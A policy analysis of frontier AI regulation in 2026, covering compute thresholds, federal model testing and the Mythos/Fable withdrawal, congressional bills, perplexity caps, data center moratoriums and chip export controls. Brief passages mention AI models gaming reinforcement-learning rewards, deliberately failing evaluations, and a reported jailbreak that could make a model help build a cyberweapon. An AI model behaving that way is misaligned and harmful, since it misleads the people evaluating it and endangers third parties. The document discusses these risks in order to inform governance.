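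| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk," meaning risk that could affect society as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. A company can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same classification to a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

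California requires every developer above its threshold to publish a report when releasing a new frontier model. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's law is similar after amendments in 2026, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

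The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore be subject to all the European duties and none of these state duties. The 70-billion-parameter model would be subject to neither set, although the EU has lighter documentation rules for smaller general-purpose models.

Neither state law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Under this approach, a company largely writes the standard that the state then holds it to, so a company that expects to be accused of breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied it, and part of the dispute was about what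 the framework's wording meant.

The penalties also differ greatly. At Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $6 billion in Europe and $1 million in California, which is less than three minutes of that revenue.

### Where compute misjudges a model

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) made a broader version of this criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

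Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk." Compute indicates how accurately a model predicts text. That accuracy is a rough guide to what the model can do, which is a rough guide to the harm it might cause. Each step adds error. If all three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

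Reasoning at run time further weakens the connection between training compute and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard high school mathematics exam when it answered each once. With the same training compute, it solved 83 percent when it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, and 93 percent when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

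Smaller models can also outperform larger ones. OpenAI released o1-mini at the same time as o1-preview, an early version of o1, and charged 80 percent less for it. On the same exam, o1-mini scored 70 percent and o1-preview 44.6 percent. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to specialize in mathematics, science and coding, and it knew less about other subjects. A narrow skill is enough for some kinds of harm, so a regulator can't dismiss a model because it is weak in other areas.

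Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's answers, makes it possible to copy such skills with little extra training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own much larger reasoning model. In DeepSeek's tests, the small model scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics exam, against 63.6 percent for o1-mini. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The small model's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 4,500 times as much. A regulator relying on a compute threshold would therefore hardly notice the extra training that made the model so much better.

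The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if distilling it took more than $5 million of computing. DeepSeek's small model would have cost far less than that to distill.

Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less accurate over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years later using one-sixteenth as much compute, or 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would fall below even the EU's threshold, despite being as capable as a model that had reached California's.

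More models cross each training-compute threshold as companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Exact current counts are unavailable because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A fixed threshold can cover many ordinary models while missing some efficient ones.

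### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that exceeding one should only lead to closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler propose that a developer above the threshold notify the government and test its model, with the results determining which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users, even though a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

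Using a threshold only to decide which models to examine is a good answer to the complaint that it covers harmless ones. If 100 models cross the threshold and only five turn out to be dangerous, the developers of the other 95 have paid for some testing and paperwork. The approach does much less for models below the threshold, because nobody has a legal reason to examine a distilled model with dangerous skills that never reaches it.

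Lawmakers can reduce this problem by giving the regulator other ways to select models. The EU lets the Commission consider a model's abilities and number of users as well as its compute. A lower compute threshold also makes sense where a small model could do unusual damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

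The tests that a threshold triggers also have to be good, because weak tests will mostly produce reassuring reports about powerful models, whether or not the models are safe. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to test models with fine-tuning and other improvements, because users will eventually add these. But testers can't anticipate every tool or prompt that someone will try after release.

### Federal testing and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

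In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's June 2 executive order in response, directs officials to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", without using a compute threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other trusted partners.

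Access under the order is voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a mandatory license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export-control law, which until then had mostly been used to restrict chip sales. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the license requirement covered foreign nationals worldwide, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

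The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could make Fable help with a working cyberweapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

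If Anthropic was right, a rule that applied the same test to every company would have restricted GPT-5.5 too, or restricted neither model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It had also been fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to an unusual danger or punishing a company they disliked.

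The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing that Congress never authorized. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but worries that a president could secretly favor one company or give one political party early access before an election. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

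The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) had reported in August that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were outside the review. If so, the government has exempted the models that would be hardest to withdraw later.

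Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could help both hackers and developers who want to game it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen based on compute or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. This would combine the federal approach with the filter Heim and Koessler recommend.

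The White House has since sought broader commitments. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

### Three bills in Congress

Three main proposals in Congress would give the government clear authority over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

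Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent organizations to check the models and set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

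Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute could add safeguards missing from the current system, such as a published test and a deadline for the government's answer. But it would also make every release wait for a government decision, even when officials have no particular reason for concern.

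The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company could use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, which a license for public release would not cover. The bill would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

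The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how fast the resources for developing them grow. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill goes this far. CAISI officials would have to predict how much more capable the next model will be, which even its developers are often unsure about.

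Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report, the largest training runs would use eight times as much compute by then.

The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A federal draft from earlier in 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but considers it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

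### Limiting capability by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

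Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

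Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures how well a model has learned to predict text. If a developer finds a training method that needs half as much compute, the model can fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity will still reflect the improvement. Developers can also forecast perplexity before a large training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that prediction errors fall predictably as models, data and compute grow.

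Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate on a measure. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong. A model's perplexity on ordinary text shows little about how well the model uses software tools or how much it gains from an hour of reasoning. A lead over humans in predicting text also can't by itself show that a model is dangerous. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 beat people at this task, and that model could hardly have run a cyberattack.

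Perplexity can also change without any change in ability. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has 4. A regulator could correct for this by choosing the test text and measuring predictions per character instead of per token. It would be harder to stop a company from training its model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its skill at programming.

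Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan argues that limits on improving text prediction would therefore give companies a reason to put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because this kind of training rewards results, and a model may learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend.

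A limit that combined several measures would be harder to evade. A company that kept perplexity high by relying on reinforcement learning would still use a lot of compute, and its model would still do well on tests of hacking or research. The SAFE AI Act would allow such a combination, since CAISI could limit both the growth of a model's abilities and the resources a company uses to develop it.

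## Regulating chips, cloud services and data centers

Officials can find the building where a company plans to train a model even if they can't tell how dangerous the model is. A large data center needs permits, a big power connection and thousands of chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Developers without their own data centers usually rent computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Governments can therefore regulate the buildings, the chips or the rental contracts.

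### Three reasons to restrict infrastructure

Supporters of these measures have different goals. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to slow AI down. Their bill to stop construction of AI data centers would "give democracy a chance to catch up," according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

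Others see a pause mainly as a means to another goal. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a more practical version of this argument in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which recommends a temporary national pause so that states, towns and utility commissions have time to write lasting rules.

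A third group is concerned about who owns the infrastructure. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose treating parts of the AI supply chain like railroads or electric utilities. Their proposal could succeed without reducing the amount of computing. Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* criticizes the Sanders bill from the left because the bill would leave corporations in control of AI once construction resumed.

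The states made Meta change its apps and agree to pay billions of dollars without stopping any construction, so Jacobin's "only" goes too far. But a pause gives a government bargaining power, and the amount depends on where else the company can build. If a company could build an equally good data center in the next county for an extra $40 million, the first county can demand concessions worth up to about $40 million before the company leaves. If the whole state pauses and the nearest alternative costs an extra $150 million, the limit rises to $150 million. A national pause would leave only foreign sites, which helps explain why the Sanders bill would also restrict exports of computing hardware.

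### A pause until Congress acts

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25, would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed certain laws. The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the moratorium by dividing a large data center into several small buildings.

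Twenty megawatts is enough for serious AI work. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 20 megawatts can supply about 14,000 of them. Each performs up to about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, together they would perform

14,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10^18 operations a second.

They would reach California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 210 days. Newer chips do more with the same power, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing each year.

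Under the bill, the moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and let communities reject new data centers. Those data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval for advanced models, would only partly meet these conditions.

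Congress is unlikely to pass the bill, as AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported when its sponsors announced it. But Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

### State and local pauses

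| Place | Size covered | What stops | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, governor's order | 50 megawatts and above | State environmental permits | In force since July |
| New York, legislature's bill | Above 20 megawatts | New permits, for one year | On its way to the governor |
| Maine | Above 20 megawatts | New data centers until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| Texas | 75 megawatts and above | Final approval to connect to the grid | In force; audit due December 10 |

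Governor Kathy Hochul's order in New York is the country's first statewide moratorium. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline, though people often describe it as a one-year pause. The moratorium lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

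According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), towns can still issue their own permits, and the state can still approve applications it had accepted as complete before the order. The order also makes a rough distinction between uses of computing by exempting data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would pause permits for data centers above 20 megawatts for a year and require a local public hearing before any later approval, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. DLA Piper adds that some renewable energy and labor duties would apply from 5 megawatts. On December 2, supporters were still urging Hochul to sign the bill, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers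 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Maine nearly enacted a data center moratorium first. Its legislature approved one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it over a single project in the town of Jay. In the veto message, Mills (2026) agreed that the state should examine the effects of large data centers "without delay" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay, where local officials wanted the investment. Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*, reported that the House then voted 72 to 65 for the bill. An override required two-thirds of those votes, or 92, so it failed by 20.

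In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators on August 3 to audit data centers before letting them connect to the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, stopped giving final approval to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT (2026) listed 17 large projects that lacked only that approval and would eventually draw up to 6,608 megawatts in total.

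The audit is partly a response to inflated demand, because some developers request power at several sites but intend to build at only one. About 1,800 projects have asked to connect to the Texas grid. Together they have requested about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. The audit covers the 250 to 300 projects furthest along, which total about 200 gigawatts (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These developers must show that they control their land and have financial backing of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A 500-megawatt project would need $25 million, which is little compared with the cost of building it but a lot for a developer who is only holding a place in line.

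ERCOT had already planned most of these checks, so Abbott's order mainly moved them earlier and added questions about water use and effects on neighbors. The grid operator plans to file its reports on December 10, a week before the state utility commission meets. The delay will probably be longer for projects that still need a grid study. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that ERCOT will miss its April 2027 deadline for that study.

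A developer may be able to avoid a grid freeze by generating its own power. The Texas review covers whether each project will do so (Lahoti and Suazo, 2026, *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*). New York's method is harder to avoid this way because large gas turbines usually need an environmental permit too.

Towns and counties have gone further than most states. Brookings counted at least 100 local moratoriums by late July, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to the news list beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun has the world's largest concentration of very large data centers (Ruddock, 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*).

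Some local pauses lead to permanent limits. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. In other places, the threat of a pause has encouraged ordinary regulation. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter rules in early December while environmental justice groups pressed for a moratorium.

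State lawmakers have also become less eager to subsidize data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 32 percent of the data center bills in an earlier sample created or increased incentives, compared with about 11 percent of those from the 2026 sessions. Ending a tax break is a less visible form of infrastructure regulation than a moratorium, but it can also affect where companies build.

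### Less construction, or construction somewhere else

There is better evidence that pauses on data center construction move it elsewhere than that they reduce it. The AI Now Institute cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which moved a data center project across the state line to Mississippi after opposition in Memphis. The site still affects the air in Memphis, but Tennessee officials have less control over it.

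Singapore had a similar experience on a larger scale. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began to allow a few again in 2022. During and after the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so it would have attracted some of them anyway.

The American pauses are too recent to appear clearly in national construction figures, and many projects had permits before the pauses began. Meta's capital spending was very high in the third quarter of 2026, just as the New York and Texas measures took effect. That spending reflects earlier decisions and covers many sites, so it shows only that the pauses had not yet forced Meta, one of the largest builders, to cut back.

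New York is also a small part of the market. DLA Piper put the power requests waiting in New York's queue at nearly 12 gigawatts in May, about one-fortieth of those in Texas. If New York refused them all, a few large projects elsewhere could replace the lost capacity. The Texas freeze could do more to slow national growth, but so far it has delayed the 17 finished projects by about four months. That doesn't reduce the amount of computing in the long run if developers still complete the buildings.

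How much it matters that a data center relocates depends on the aim of regulation. Moving one from New York to Ohio does almost nothing to slow AI, but it may still protect a New York town's water. The company may also have offered concessions before it left.

### Objections to moratoriums

Brookings argues that moratoriums can temporarily quiet local opposition but "will not slow the national momentum," although it gives no construction figures to support this. It wants developers to disclose more about their projects and states to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. It also warns that broadly written permanent bans could damage the digital economy. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly recommends turning companies' voluntary promises about power and water into enforceable federal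 standards.

Texas's experience suggests that companies may not disclose their resource use without some pressure. The state surveyed 377 companies about their data centers' use of water and power, and only 28 replied. In the new audit, any large project that doesn't answer loses its place in the first group that ERCOT will study, which gives developers a strong reason to reply. But Texas could have made that threat without holding back the 17 projects that were ready to connect, so the case supports penalizing companies that don't reply more than it supports a general freeze.

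Depp (2026) makes a broader case against moratoriums in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, a post on the blog of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank that favors free markets. Depp argues that demand for computing continues when a government blocks a data center, so developers build it elsewhere and the tax revenue goes there too. Depp also argues that a moratorium treats serious and speculative projects alike and does not add power plants, and that scarcity can protect companies that already own data centers.

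Depp's alternative is to charge data centers for the costs they create. A utility can require a long contract, a deposit, and minimum payments even if the customer uses less power than it reserved. Utilities had created at least 38 special tariffs for large customers by early 2026, 30 of them since the start of 2025. There is some evidence from Ohio that such terms work. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in 2023 and reopened in 2025 under a tariff that makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve. The tariff cut requests from about 30 gigawatts to 13 without forbidding anyone to build, although the earlier freeze gave regulators time to design it.

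Data centers can substantially raise costs for other customers when supply is tight. Depp cites a study by the consulting firm E3 of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. The study attributed about half of a recent rise in the price of reserving power supplies to growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to retiring power plants, slow connections for new ones and other supply problems. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, paid for the study, so its finding that data centers caused much of the increase is more striking than its conclusion that they had not received systematic subsidies in the past.

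Depp also says regulators should ignore what customers use electricity for and apply the same rules to a 450-megawatt chemical plant and a 450-megawatt data center, because both may put the same strain on the grid. This argument is persuasive if the harm is higher bills or dry wells. But it doesn't address the concern of Sanders, who wants to restrict data centers because of what AI may do to jobs and human survival. A data center that pays for all its electricity could still be used to train a dangerous model.

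A megawatt limit is a crude answer to that danger because it restricts harmful and harmless computing alike. A 60-megawatt data center could run an Instagram feed, a search for new drugs or a model that attacks computer networks. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from misusing a small model on a few chips. But an inspector can read a power meter without access to a company's code, and a developer can't lower the reading by making its model fail a test on purpose. Officials also don't have to decide in advance which kind of AI is dangerous, which is useful while experts disagree. However, the limit would delay a great deal of useful computing.

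### Controls on chip exports

Chips are easier to hide than data centers, but only a few companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to limit China's military and AI capabilities, so they don't reduce the computing power available to Meta or Google at home. They might even increase it, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers instead.

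The rules measure a chip's total processing performance:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. A second test covers some slower chips that have high performance for their area.

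Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the limits. The original 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the connection test, which brought the H800 under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400.

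The law has since changed with the politics. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, but it reversed course that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would review exports to China of chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the main limit. Sellers must show that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The department kept its presumption of refusal for faster chips.

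The Sanders bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls for in the United States. Few if any countries would have such laws at first. Chinese chipmakers could still supply the countries under the ban, so it would slow AI abroad only as long as American hardware remained much better or more plentiful than Chinese hardware.

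### Smuggling

Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a less restricted country and send them on to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would fill ten 20-megawatt data centers.

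Court cases prove that smuggling happens but are weaker evidence of its scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. Prosecutors said others involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. That is 4 percent of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate, so either investigators are missing most of the trade or the estimate is too high.

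Signal delays could help verify a chip's location. When a chip exchanges messages with a trusted server, the delay sets a maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light, or about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server (4 × 300 ÷ 2). A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a chip in Shanghai seem close to a server in Singapore. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. A location check would reveal a missing chip only after it had moved, and a smuggler might disconnect the chip from the internet.

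### Checking who rents computing power

A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. Export controls mostly apply when someone ships a chip, so they generally don't cover a Chinese developer who uses a data center in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that providing such access can require a license if the provider knows the customer will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training is harder to regulate under existing law.

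Customer-identity checks would give officials more information about these rentals. Banks already follow "know your customer" rules to prevent money laundering, and cloud providers could follow similar ones. Before renting out its chips, a provider would collect and verify the customer's name, address and payment details, and find out who really owns any company that is a customer. It would keep these records and report customers whose training runs were unusually large.

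In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed the rules three years later and added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden left office without putting the rules into effect. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department directly control remote use of restricted chips, and sent it to the Senate.

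Identity checks can miss a customer who uses a respectable front company, or a training run split between providers. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training at one cloud company and the same amount for reinforcement learning at another. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but each provider sees only 60 percent of that amount. A regulator would have to combine their records to notice.

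The checks also reduce customers' privacy, especially if providers have to monitor what customers compute. Names and chip-hours reveal much less than code or data. A rule limited to large rentals would exempt a student renting one chip for a weekend.

### Equal service and separation

Narechania and Sitaraman describe the AI industry as a series of layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud services, models and the products people use. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them also compete in the upper ones. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power to AI developers, sells its own AI products and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

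A utility-style duty would require a cloud provider to serve all customers on equal terms. American law has long placed similar duties on railroads and telephone companies. The provider could charge more for a larger or faster service, but it couldn't favor its own AI business or a partner's. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes $70 million in chip time, so a secret 20 percent discount would save the favored developer $14 million. In a shortage, early access to new chips might be worth much more.

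Regulators would struggle to enforce equal terms. A cloud provider can favor its own developers by giving them better technical help or telling them early about a new chip, and neither would appear on a price list. Structural separation is meant to remove the motive by barring a company from running both businesses. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, partly because railroads that owned coal mines could overcharge rival mines for transport. A similar rule would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google choose between renting out computing power and selling AI models.

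Separation would also break up some useful cooperation. Google designs its chips, data centers and models together, which can reduce the cost of each. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a cloud company that invests in an AI developer counts as running both businesses. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money cloud companies invested in them on those companies' cloud services. A ban that covered only full ownership would leave these arrangements in place.

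A rule separating cloud services from AI would limit the power of companies that rent computing to their rivals. It would have little effect on Meta if Meta kept its data centers for its own products, and it wouldn't change how Instagram earns money.

### Cloud cases in Europe and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish within about a year. Neither service meets the act's usual size tests, but the Commission can also designate a service because businesses depend on it to reach customers. In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the act's duties, which lawmakers wrote largely for consumer platforms, suit cloud services.

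Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished a study of the cloud market in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' cloud spending, and fewer than 1 percent of customers changed providers each year. The authority found that fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between providers discouraged switching. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to use on rivals' clouds. It recommended investigating both companies further under a newer law that would allow it to set rules for their conduct.

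British customers spent about £10.5 billion on these cloud services in 2024. If prices were even 5 percent above the competitive level, customers overpaid by about £500 million that year.

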